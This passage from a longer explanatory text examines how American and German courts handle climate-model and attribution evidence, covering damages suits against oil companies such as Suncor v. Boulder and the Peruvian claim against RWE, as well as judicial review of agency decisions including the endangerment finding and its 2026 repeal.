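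The award also depends on when the money will be spent, because courts generally convert a future cost into the sum that would cover it if invested today. The rate of return an economist assumes can change the award more than the choice of climate model does. At 3% a year, $100 million due in 50 years takes about $23 million today, and at 5% it takes about $9 million.

### From one company's emissions to a local loss

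In 2003 the physicist Myles Allen suggested dividing liability among emitters. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, the fraction of attributable risk is two-thirds, and each emitter would pay its share of two-thirds of the damage. Many courts instead apply a "but for" test, which requires the plaintiff to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's actions.

The best-known attempt to meet that test is *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025). It estimates, in three steps, how much income people around the world lost between 1991 and 2020 because of extreme heat caused by 111 fossil-fuel companies.

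The researchers began with a public database that estimates each company's emissions from its production records, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. They ran a simple climate model, FaIR, with all the world's emissions, then with one company's emissions removed, and took the difference as that company's contribution to warming. They repeated each experiment 1,001 times with different settings to cover the uncertainty in the carbon cycle and the climate's response. They estimated that Chevron's emissions were responsible for about 0.025°C of warming in 2020. With all emissions included, the model gave 1.05°C of human-caused warming for 2010–2019, close to the IPCC's best estimate of 1.07°C.

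FaIR produces only a global average, so Callahan and Mankin estimated the local effect in a second step. They used 80 runs of full climate models to estimate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each state or province for every degree of global warming. By this method, ExxonMobil's emissions made those days 0.036°C hotter on average across the world.

The last step turned heat into money. From records of regional economies between 1979 and 2016, they estimated how growth changes when the five hottest days get hotter. In simplified form,

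change in growth per extra degree = b₁ + b₂ × T

where T is the region's average temperature over the year and b₁ and b₂ are numbers fitted to the data. The result is negative where T is above about 14°C, and in cooler regions it is close to zero or positive. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth per degree. In a tropical region with a $100 billion economy that lost exactly one point, ExxonMobil's 0.036°C would cost about $36 million in that year. The calculation assumes that economies recover from a hot year within two or three years.

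Added up over all regions and years, the losses are very large:

| Emitter | Heat losses, 1991–2020 (trillions of 2020 US dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 companies | 28 | 12–49 |

Callahan and Mankin also found that each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 caused about $834 billion of these losses. Chevron's $1.98 trillion corresponds to about 2.4% of emissions, and the 0.025°C of warming attributed to Chevron is also about 2.4% of the total. For worldwide heat losses, the long calculation gives much the same answer as dividing the total loss by share of emissions. Its advantage is that it can estimate the loss in a particular region or from a particular event.

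The estimates for single events are less certain. For the 2012 heatwave in the United States, Chevron's share of the loss was $28.8 billion, with a 90% range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, it was $2.8 billion, but the range extended from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A Russian plaintiff might still persuade a court that a loss was more likely than not, but would have trouble proving its size.

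### What the companies can dispute

Callahan and Mankin acknowledge that the "but for" comparison removes a company's emissions and leaves everything else the same, including the world oil trade. Chevron could argue that if it had never pumped any oil, its customers would have bought from someone else and the heatwave would have been just as hot. A plaintiff would reply that a polluter does not usually escape liability just because a rival would have polluted instead, and climate science cannot settle this disagreement.

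The court would also have to choose when to start counting emissions. For an emitter with 5% of the world's total, the heat losses come to $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850. They fall to $3.3 trillion from 1977, the date of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion from 1990. A court might choose one of the later dates if it thinks companies should pay only for what they sold after they could have known of the danger.

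Economists have more serious doubts about the last step. The regression removes permanent differences between regions and shocks that hit the whole world in the same year. It cannot easily remove the effect of a civil war or banking crisis that struck one region in a hot year, and a few such cases could make heat look more damaging than it is. Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess argue in *The Empirically Inscrutable Climate-Economy Relationship* that better data will not narrow the wide spread in estimates of climate damage. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted a prominent paper estimating the cost of warming, after other economists found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the result. Callahan and Mankin had cited that paper, but they used their own damage formula.

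Other critics attack the physics. In *The Faux Science of Outlawing Fossil Fuels*, Everett and Tomb (2025) complain that Callahan and Mankin assume without support that industrial carbon dioxide causes catastrophic warming. This objection is weaker because Callahan and Mankin add up losses from warming that has already happened, and the oil companies have mostly not disputed in court that humans caused it.

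Multnomah County's main problem is that the study does not fit its claim. The calculation stops in 2020, a year before the heat dome. It measures the income of everyone in a region, while a county normally recovers only its own losses, such as spending on ambulances and hospital beds. Oregon's average temperature is also well below 14°C, in the range where the formula shows little or no harm from hotter extremes. The full calculation finds small losses in cool regions because it also counts the rise in average temperature. But the county's own records of deaths and spending would be better evidence of what the heat dome cost.

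The county also damaged its evidence. In 2025 Chevron asked Judge Benjamin Souede to strike two papers from *Nature* because the county's lead lawyer, Roger Worthington, had not told the court of his involvement with them. One acknowledged "partial support" from him, and drafts of the other had appeared on his firm's website. E&E News' *Judge scolds Oregon lawyer for ‘gobsmacking failure’ in climate lawsuit* reports that Souede found too little evidence of fraud and let the papers stay, but called the lawyer's behaviour "so completely out of bounds it almost defies belief". *Climate Lawfare Suffers Another Setback In Oregon* (Blackmon, 2025), a hostile opinion piece, adds that Souede said he would give the papers no weight. One of them appears to be Callahan and Mankin's, published that April.

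Anyone can rerun this calculation, and a lawyer's involvement does not make it wrong. But judges deciding whether to admit an expert often ask whether the research was independent of the lawsuit, and the defendants can easily argue that this research was not.

### Judge Alsup's tutorial

A hearing in San Francisco in March 2018 showed how much of climate science an oil company was willing to accept. San Francisco and Oakland had sued BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell for the cost of sea walls and other protection from rising seas. Judge William Alsup told both sides to teach him the science and gave them eight questions to answer, including what had caused the ice ages.

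Three scientists spoke for the cities, including Myles Allen, who fifteen years earlier had proposed dividing liability by share. The companies brought no scientist. Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, presented for them and relied on the IPCC's fifth assessment. He accepted its conclusion that humans were extremely likely to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century.

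Boutrous disputed who was responsible, saying that the IPCC blamed emissions on growing populations and economies, not on the companies that extract oil. He also emphasized the uncertainties the IPCC had reported. He spoke only for Chevron, so Alsup gave the other four companies two weeks to say whether they disagreed.

Supporters of the suits welcomed Chevron's concession that people had warmed the planet, but the cities had to prove more than that. Chevron had not agreed that the sea in San Francisco Bay would rise by any particular amount, that the cities needed walls of a particular height, or that it should pay for them. The tutorial also did not test the science, because nobody testified under oath or faced cross-examination.

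Alsup dismissed both suits that June. He accepted that fossil fuels had warmed the planet and raised the sea and would continue to do so, but wrote that the case did not depend on the science. He thought a judge or jury should not decide for the whole world whether the benefits of fossil fuels had been worth the harm. The Ninth Circuit set his ruling aside in 2020 because he had wrongly treated the cities' claims as federal, and the suits eventually went back to the state courts.

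### Why the choice of law decides these cases

A case can end if the court decides that the claim falls under federal rather than state law. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the judge-made federal law under which states had sued power companies over their emissions. A city therefore has almost nothing to sue under if only federal law can govern claims about greenhouse gases, but it can use ordinary claims such as nuisance, negligence and deception if state law governs.

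Courts have split on this, mainly because they describe the suits differently. New York City sued five oil companies and told the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, that it wanted damages, not regulation. The judges dismissed the case in 2021. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* quotes their view that the city wanted to impose strict liability for emissions "no matter where in the world" companies or their customers had released them. The Maryland Supreme Court agreed in 2026 and dismissed three suits by local governments. Justice Brynja Booth wrote that "no amount of creative pleading" could hide an attempt to regulate global conduct through state law.

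Hawaii's highest court took the opposite view in 2023 and let Honolulu's suit continue. It said the case concerned misleading marketing and a failure to warn, which state law has long covered. The Colorado Supreme Court allowed Boulder's suit to go ahead in May 2025.

At this stage judges assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and ask whether the law would allow a remedy, so none of these four courts had to decide whether a climate model was reliable. Honolulu's win did not depend on having better projections than Baltimore, and a more accurate model of the Chesapeake Bay would not have changed the result in the Maryland suits.

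ExxonMobil and Suncor took the Colorado ruling to the US Supreme Court, which heard *Suncor v. Boulder* on 5 October 2026. The companies argued that Colorado, as the harmed state, cannot apply its own law to pollution from elsewhere. They relied on earlier decisions about pollution that crosses state borders, which, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*, distinguish the state where pollution starts from the state where it does harm. Their lawyer warned that some 90,000 municipalities could ask juries to set energy policy. The Trump administration supported the companies, although it has also repealed the finding that obliged EPA to regulate greenhouse gases.

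Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the suit would not limit anyone's emissions and would only make the companies pay for some of the damage. According to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026), even liberal justices asked whether damages for deceptive marketing would have the same effect as an order to cut emissions. Justice Kavanaugh said that four of the Court's decisions since 1972 had already made interstate pollution a federal matter. Justice Jackson thought the case had come to the Court too early, because no jury had heard it and no court had entered judgment.

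The justices had not ruled by 20 November 2026, according to *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026). KSUT did not expect a decision before spring 2027 (*SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder*, 2026). Justice Alito has withdrawn from the case, and a four–four tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place, as would a finding that the Court lacks jurisdiction. A broad win for the companies could end most similar suits across the country before anyone tests their evidence.

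Several states, first Vermont and then New York, have tried to avoid the problems of a lawsuit by passing laws that charge oil companies for climate damage. When the federal government sued over New York's law, Mankin (2026) submitted a statement saying that published methods can estimate a state's losses from one company's emissions. Two federal district courts have since struck down the New York law.

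### Deception changes what the science has to show

Local governments can improve their chances by suing over what companies said rather than what they emitted. In autumn 2026 another Oregon judge, Adele Ridenour, rejected 20 of the 21 arguments for dismissing the Multnomah suit. Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants* reports that she reasoned that the county wants damages for the companies' deception of Oregonians, not for the pollution itself.

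This helps the county with the choice of law but makes causation harder to prove. Callahan and Mankin compare the real world with one in which a company released no emissions, but a deception claim requires a comparison with one in which the company told the truth and probably still sold a lot of oil. The county's experts would have to estimate how much less fuel people would have burned if Exxon had published its own projections in the late 1970s. Climate models can't be used to estimate that, and historians and economists could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

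Suppose that honest advertising would have cut a company's sales by 10%. If all of its emissions caused a loss of $100 million, the deception would account for about $10 million of that. The plaintiffs might do better to argue that the deception delayed regulation of the whole industry, since regulation could have cut emissions much further, but they would then have to show what governments would have done without the deception.

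A jury may have to consider such estimates before the end of the decade. A Washington state judge has set a February 2028 trial in suits by two Native American tribes, who accuse oil companies of playing down the dangers of their fuel (Riley, 2026, *Oil Titans Denied 2029 Trial Date In Wash. Tribes' Climate Suits*).

### The retirement of the highest scenario

A city whose suit reaches the stage of proving future costs will have to defend its emissions scenario, and RCP8.5, the scenario behind many of the most alarming figures, has lost credibility. The IPCC used RCP8.5 in its fifth assessment and a successor, SSP5-8.5, in its sixth. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet would be trapping in 2100.

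Modellers dropped this high-emissions scenario from the set they are preparing for the IPCC's seventh assessment. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that emissions this high "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly than the scenario assumed. Their new High scenario still assumes that governments will roll back existing policies. bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026) puts warming in the highest scenario at 3.3°C by 2100, down from 4.6°C in the old set.

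Climate modellers dropped an assumption about emissions, which does not show that their climate models were wrong. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, recounts that President Trump announced that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" A defendant can fairly say that the assumption was too high, and critics had been saying so for years before 2026.

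Retiring the scenario does not affect attribution. Callahan and Mankin's model runs end in 2020 and use estimates of what companies and countries actually emitted, so they needed no scenario of the future. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire nonetheless connects the retired scenario with their dollar figures and with Multnomah County's suit.

The retirement of RCP8.5 matters most for the cost of future protection. If an engineer designed a sea wall or cooling system for the warming in that scenario, the defendant can now ask for a new design and a lower award. Seeley's figure of 9.8°F of warming in Montana by 2100 also comes from RCP8.5, although her decision did not depend on it. Costs that fall before about 2050 should change much less, because the scenarios project similar warming until then.

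Warming could also still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than the central estimate, according to the modellers' own summary, IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. A city may be wise to build for that possibility, since a wall that is too low can fail completely. But that does not settle whether a defendant should pay for the extra height, because a plaintiff usually has to show that a future loss is probable.

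The new scenarios do not come with probabilities a court could use either, as Van Vuuren and his colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and decline to assign any. They do expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, because they designed both to be at the edge of what is plausible. An expert who has to show that a cost is more likely than not would therefore do better to start from the Medium scenario, which extends current policies, and present the High one as a test of how much the cost could grow.

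That choice can also be challenged. The new scenarios all leave out the damage that climate change would do to the economy, so that other researchers don't count it twice when they estimate impacts. Severe damage might slow growth and reduce emissions, which makes the high scenarios harder to defend as complete pictures of the future. Policies can also tighten or loosen. A court that ordered payment in stages and reassessed sea level every ten years would have less need to pick a scenario, but it would have to supervise the case for decades.

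### One house below a glacial lake

A German court has gone further than any American court in measuring a future risk for a damages claim of this kind. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. If ice or rock fell into the lake, the wave could flood the city. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, whose emissions one study had put at 0.47% of the world's industrial total. He asked RWE to pay about €17,000, which was 0.47% of the cost of making the lake safe.

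A lower court dismissed the claim, but in 2017 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm decided to hear evidence. In German civil cases the court usually appoints its own experts, so the judges did not have to choose between scientists hired by each side. The judges and the experts travelled to Peru in 2022 to inspect the lake and the house.

The experts estimated about a 1% chance that a flood would reach the house in the next thirty years, and found that the water there would probably be only centimetres deep and too slow to threaten the building. Luciano Lliuya's side objected that the experts had not allowed enough for future warming, which thaws the frozen ground that holds steep slopes together. The judges accepted the experts' estimate and dismissed the claim in May 2025.

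A risk of 1% in thirty years is about 1 in 3,000 a year, far below the yearly risk of a 100-year flood. That low risk explains the result, which would have been the same even if RWE had caused all of the world's emissions.

The judges also said that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German law for a share of the cost of preventing damage, even on another continent. RWE's small share of emissions did not defeat the claim, whereas the five refineries' small contribution had helped defeat the one in *Bellon*. The claim against RWE failed on the last causal step, between the lake and the plaintiff's house.

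The choice of one house mattered as much as the choice in the methyl bromide case between counting one person's risk and counting the risk to half a million members. If the city of Huaraz had sued, the experts would have had to estimate the chance of a flood reaching any of its buildings, including those closest to the river, where the water would be deeper and faster.

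## How courts review government decisions based on models

The German judges in the RWE case had to find out how likely a flood was. American judges rarely have to do this when they review an agency's decision, because they hold no trial and work from the agency's file of studies, public comments and replies. If the decision relied on a climate model, they ask whether the agency used the model reasonably and explained what it did. They can therefore uphold the decision without finding that the model is right.

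### What makes a model arbitrary

A federal court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", or breaks the law in some other way. The court normally upholds the decision if the agency considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice. The D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges to national air-pollution rules, rejects a model only if the model bears no rational relationship to what it represents.

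Agencies sometimes fail even that test. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the court threw out EPA's classification of an industrial chemical as high-risk. EPA had based the classification partly on a general model of how gases spread through the air, but the chemical is solid at room temperature, and EPA had not adequately explained why the model suited it. The judges would probably have accepted a suitable model even if it gave only rough answers.

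A projection is easier to defend in record review than at trial. At trial, Rule 702 puts the burden on the party offering the expert. In record review, the challenger must show that the agency acted unreasonably, and the agency does not have to supply an error rate.

### Predictions nobody can check yet

The leading case on scientific predictions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release no radiation. No permanent repository existed, so nobody could check this assumption. NRDC argued that it hid a real uncertainty from the people deciding whether to license a plant.

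The justices upheld the Commission's assumption 8–0. Justice O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". According to Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, the Court also relied on the Commission's openness about the uncertainty and its cautious estimates of other risks. Those cautious estimates made the optimistic assumption easier to accept.

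Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, writes that judicial deference to agencies is arguably strongest on scientific and highly technical questions. This deference is reasonable because judges know less than the agency's scientists. But it also means that judges defer most when there is least evidence to check a prediction against, whereas at a trial, thin evidence would count against the expert.

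### How the endangerment finding survived in 2012

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit a pollutant from new vehicles if, in its judgement, the pollutant contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* divides this judgement, known as an endangerment finding, into a finding that the pollution is dangerous and a finding that the vehicles' emissions contribute to it. EPA made both findings for greenhouse gases in December 2009, two years after *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

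Several states and many industry groups challenged the finding. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld it in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012).

The challengers first objected that EPA had handed over its judgement to the IPCC and two American bodies by relying on their assessment reports. The judges called this argument "little more than a semantic trick". EPA had examined how the panels worked, read their reports and considered public comments before reaching its own conclusion. They added that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question.

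EPA attributed recent warming to emissions on three lines of evidence: the physics of greenhouse gases, evidence from past climates that recent temperatures were unusual, and climate models that could reproduce the observed warming only if the runs included human emissions. For future harm, such as damage from rising seas, EPA relied on the assessments' projections. The judges summarised this evidence without comparing models or asking how well each had performed, because they gave EPA "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data within its expertise.

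Industry groups argued that the science was too uncertain to support the finding. The judges answered that Congress had written a precautionary law, which lets EPA act on dangers it can reasonably anticipate. They relied on *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. There, EPA had looked for a safe concentration of lead in the air but gave up because people's intake of lead from food varied too much. The court still upheld EPA's finding of danger, which set no threshold.

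Texas wanted EPA to state how much greenhouse gas or warming would be dangerous. The judges replied that danger combines probability and severity, so EPA could act on a small risk of great harm or a large risk of lesser harm. Footnote 23 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* describes a similar trade-off for deciding who can sue. EPA's task was easier than a plaintiff's because the agency could weigh probability against severity without putting a number on either.

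The challengers also pointed to mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 report. The judges found only two, about the share of the Netherlands that lies below sea level and the speed at which Himalayan glaciers were shrinking, and EPA had relied on neither. It was sensible to consider whether EPA had relied on the errors, because the report drew on about 18,000 peer-reviewed studies and almost any work of that size will contain some mistakes.

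The ruling is strong authority for using assessment reports but weaker support for any particular projection. The judges said it was not their role to decide how convincing the evidence was. Unlike Judge Sessions in Vermont, they had heard no cross-examination.

The judges also rejected the challengers' argument that EPA should consider whether regulating vehicles would do any good, an issue that became important in 2026. They held that this had nothing to do with the question Congress had given EPA, which was whether greenhouse gases endanger people. On review, the Supreme Court struck down parts of EPA's related permit rules for factories and other fixed sources but left the endangerment finding in place.

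### Sea ice in 2095

The Endangered Species Act protects a species as "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. In 2012 the National Marine Fisheries Service gave this status to bearded seals in the Bering and Chukchi seas, although their numbers had not yet fallen. The seals give birth and nurse their pups on ice floes over shallow water, where they can reach food on the sea floor. The Service expected that by 2095 warming would leave several breeding areas without ice in spring.

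Oil companies, the State of Alaska and local governments sued. A trial judge overturned the listing in 2014, calling a prediction more than 50 years ahead "too speculative and remote". The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016).

The Service had tested the climate models from the IPCC's 2007 assessment against observed sea ice before using them. Six performed reliably in the Chukchi and East Siberian seas, four in the Beaufort and eastern Bering seas, and one in the western Bering Sea. It then projected the ice for each month from March to July, in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, under medium and high emissions.

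This is close to what Engel and Overpeck recommended, because the Service checked the relevant variable in the relevant region. The result for the western Bering Sea is still much weaker than the others because it rests on a single model.

The challengers accepted that sea ice would melt but disputed the projections after 2050, when the choice of emissions scenario matters much more. The judges agreed that these projections might be volatile but held that the Service could still use them. The law required the best data available, which "does not mean the best scientific data possible". The Service had explained its method and admitted the method's limits. One of its own reviewers had warned that people were greatly underestimating the uncertainty of 80-year predictions, but most of the independent reviewers supported the Service.

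The trial judge had also wanted to know how far the population would fall, what number of seals would mean extinction, and how probable that was. The Ninth Circuit held that the Act did not require these figures, though it accepted the Service's reading of "likely" as "more likely than not". At a civil trial, a plaintiff would have had to defend each step from warming to lost ice to fewer seals.

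The law firm Holland & Knight (2016) noted that the ruling extended the foreseeable future almost 50 years beyond any earlier listing. The decision depended less on projections for 2095 than that extension suggests, because the Service also projected that by mid-century, in the months the seals needed ice, most of it would be gone from much of their habitat. The judges wrote that the losses would be devastating even if warming stopped after 2050.

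Judge Hurwitz, one of the three judges, later wrote the majority opinion in *Juliana*. The young plaintiffs in *Juliana* also had projections to 2100, but they needed a court to order a remedy that Congress had not provided. In the species case, Congress had already told an agency to protect species from future threats and the agency had acted, so the judges only had to uphold its decision.

### Lobster gear and the worst case

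The D.C. Circuit rejected another decision by the same fisheries agency in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). The dispute was over how many North Atlantic right whales die after becoming entangled in lobster gear. Only about 368 of the whales remained, and the Endangered Species Act prohibits a federally licensed fishery from operating in a way that is likely to jeopardise their survival.

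The Service estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. From 2010 to 2018, however, it had traced only two deaths or serious injuries to American fishing gear. The true number is almost certainly higher, because researchers find fewer than half of the carcasses and often cannot tell whose gear was involved. The Service had to estimate the rest, and it attributed half of the unseen deaths and half of those of unknown origin to the United States, although most of the fatal entanglements it could trace had occurred in Canada.

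When the data allowed a range of values, the Service generally chose the one that implied more danger to the whales. It described some of its modelling as a worst case and acknowledged that the results "very likely" overestimated the chance that the population would decline. It believed that Congress required this approach, because a 1979 committee report had mentioned giving species "the benefit of the doubt".

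Judge Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous court that the Act itself contains no such language. He read "likely" as "more likely than not", citing the Ninth Circuit's seal decision, so an agency cannot show that an outcome is likely with a model it knows is probably too pessimistic. He noted that in 1979 Congress had changed a flat ban on jeopardising species to a ban on actions likely to do so. He added that when Congress wants an agency to err on the side of caution it says so, as it did in the Clean Air Act.

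Worst-case assumptions also compound. Suppose an estimate depends on five independent quantities, and for each one the analyst picks a value so bad that there is only a 10% chance of anything as bad or worse. Each choice might seem cautious, but the chance that all five quantities are that bad is 1 in 100,000, so the final estimate can be far more extreme than any one assumption.

The Service argued that it was entitled to the deference the Supreme Court had shown in *Baltimore Gas*. Ginsburg treated the dispute as one about the meaning of the Act, which he concluded the Service had misread. He did not decide that the figure of 46 deaths was wrong or that an unbiased analysis could not have supported it. Because the Service had applied its presumption throughout, the judges could not tell what it would have concluded otherwise. They struck down its analysis of the lobster and crab fisheries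 but left the resulting fishing restrictions in force while the Service reconsidered them.

*Turning Tides*, a critique in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, goes too far when it argues that the ruling stops the Service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. Ginsburg wrote that courts should defer to predictions that the Service makes by accepted scientific methods. But he also wrote that if the Service cannot make a reasoned prediction, it must disregard the possible harm, because its own regulations count only effects that are reasonably certain.

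That part of the ruling disadvantages species that scientists know little about. In the seal case, the agency could protect the animals despite missing population data, whereas in the whale case a complete lack of evidence about an effect would favour the fishery. The rulings do not directly conflict, because the two courts were applying different parts of the Act, but they show that the outcome can depend heavily on which side the law favours when data are missing.

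An agency that used only the highest emissions scenario to decide what was likely could lose in court for the same reason the fisheries agency did, unless it relied on a law that lets it guard against less probable harms.

### Why EPA repealed the endangerment finding

In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding and repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) rests on three grounds:

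- The best reading of the Clean Air Act is that its section on vehicles covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and does not cover global warming.
- Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance, and EPA has none here.
- Regulating vehicles would be futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would barely change the climate.

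The first two grounds are purely legal, but the third is partly scientific and relies on climate models. EPA says its own modelling confirmed outside modelling that put the effect on temperature and sea level well within the margin of error for measuring them.

Even a change too small to measure can do harm if it affects enough people. The models named in EPA's rule include FaIR, which Callahan and Mankin used in tracing very large heat-related economic losses to one company's small share of warming. Economists can dispute the dollar figures, but a small number from a climate model does not by itself show that the damage is small.

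The futility argument also conflicts with the 2012 ruling that the effectiveness of regulation is not part of the endangerment question. EPA could answer that it also uses futility as a separate reason for repealing the standards. Whether it can legally do so depends on the Clean Air Act, so running the models again would not settle the question.

### The Energy Department's report

EPA also made a scientific argument when it proposed the repeal in July 2025. The Energy Department had just published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by five researchers who doubt that warming is as dangerous as most climate scientists think. They argued that many models project too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather show no long-term increase in the United States, and that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. Of the five,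 John Christy had testified for the carmakers in Vermont, Judith Curry was the expert Montana did not call to testify, and Roy Spencer had co-written the 2011 article on excluding climate evidence from suits for money. The other two were Steven Koonin and Ross McKitrick.

EPA cited the report in its proposal. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, published their own review of the evidence gathered since 2009. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. The review did not reply point by point to the five researchers.

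The final rule omits the scientific argument, which EPA lists among the grounds it is "not finalizing at this time." EPA states that it has made no new finding about whether greenhouse gases are dangerous, although its administrator still has concerns about the science behind the old finding. The Energy Department's report, which was meant to support the scientific argument, helped EPA propose the repeal. A ruling for EPA on its legal grounds would therefore not mean that the judges agreed with the five researchers.

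### Deference to an agency that doubts the models

EPA could have relied on the science, by finding that climate models were too unreliable to show danger and citing the Energy Department's report. The judges would then have asked whether EPA had considered the evidence on both sides and rationally explained its choice, not whether the five researchers or the National Academies were right. They would have started from the same deference that protected the 2009 finding. The *Baltimore Gas* decision itself upheld an agency's assumption that a risk was zero.

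EPA would still have had to explain why evidence that was sufficient in 2009 had become insufficient after sixteen more years of warming and research. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It need not prove that the new policy is better, but it must give a more detailed explanation if it rejects facts it once accepted. The Supreme Court had also said in 2007 that EPA could decline to decide whether greenhouse gases contribute to warming only if the uncertainty was "so profound" that it prevented a reasoned judgement.

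The seal case shows how an agency can change course successfully. The fisheries agency had previously assessed threats from climate change only up to 2050. It acknowledged that it was dropping this limit and explained that the period should depend on the species and the data. But in the whale case, the judges faulted the same agency for adopting worst-case modelling without admitting that it had recently rejected that approach.

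Challengers would have had a good case against a repeal based on the Energy Department's report, but they might still have lost. Judges have said for decades that they will not choose between scientists, and they cannot easily start doing so because an agency has adopted the minority view. A court can require the agency to answer the majority's evidence, which is a real protection but a weaker one than a finding at trial that the evidence is correct.

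### What changed when *Chevron* ended

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a law was ambiguous, courts accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a law means.

Courts still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit used *Chevron* for questions about the meaning of the Clean Air Act and the arbitrary-and-capricious test for the scientific evidence, and *Loper Bright* overruled only *Chevron*. In July 2025, in *Alaska v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, the Ninth Circuit again applied the standard from the seal case and upheld the agency's refusal to reconsider protection for another ice-dependent species, the Arctic ringed seal. That ruling is unpublished and does not bind later courts,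 but it shows that judges still review such decisions in much the same way.

Law and science are often hard to separate, though. Projecting how much sea ice will remain in 2095 is a task for scientists, but whether 2095 falls within the "foreseeable future" is partly a legal question. In the whale case, the court treated the choice of pessimistic assumptions as a legal question a year before *Chevron* ended. Agencies can expect more such disputes, because a challenger who turns an argument about a model into one about the wording of a law no longer has to overcome deference to the agency.

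EPA cites *Loper Bright* in support of its new reading of the Clean Air Act, but under that decision the reading gets no deference, and *Massachusetts v. EPA* is against it. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a law professor who once drafted a brief making EPA's argument calls the agency's attempts to get around *Massachusetts* "wholly unpersuasive". He points out that the Supreme Court found the law clear in 2007, and that *Loper Bright* left in force earlier rulings on what laws mean. His criticism carries extra weight because he sympathizes with EPA's reading.

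### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day EPA published the repeal, and young people filed a separate challenge. A coalition of 24 states and several cities and counties followed in March. According to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 16 groups also petitioned EPA in April to reconsider, disputing its claim that cutting vehicle emissions is futile.

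The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that an April order set deadlines only for preliminary motions, including one to suspend the repeal while the court considered the case. On 15 August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) reported that the motions were still undecided and that the court had set no schedule for the main arguments. Both writers support the repeal and accuse the court of stalling, but the large number of parties could also explain the delay.

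The Supreme Court may make the final decision. Nilsen (2026) notes in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate* that all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who worked in the Obama White House, told Nilsen that the administration hopes to find five votes for arguments that lost in 2007.

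EPA's decision to base the repeal on legal rather than scientific grounds affects how long a win in court would last. If the agency had repealed the endangerment finding because it doubted the models, a later administration could have made a new finding from the evidence. But if the Supreme Court holds that the Clean Air Act does not let EPA regulate greenhouse gases, only Congress could restore that power, even if the projections improve.

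## Scientific assessments and the judges' manual on evidence

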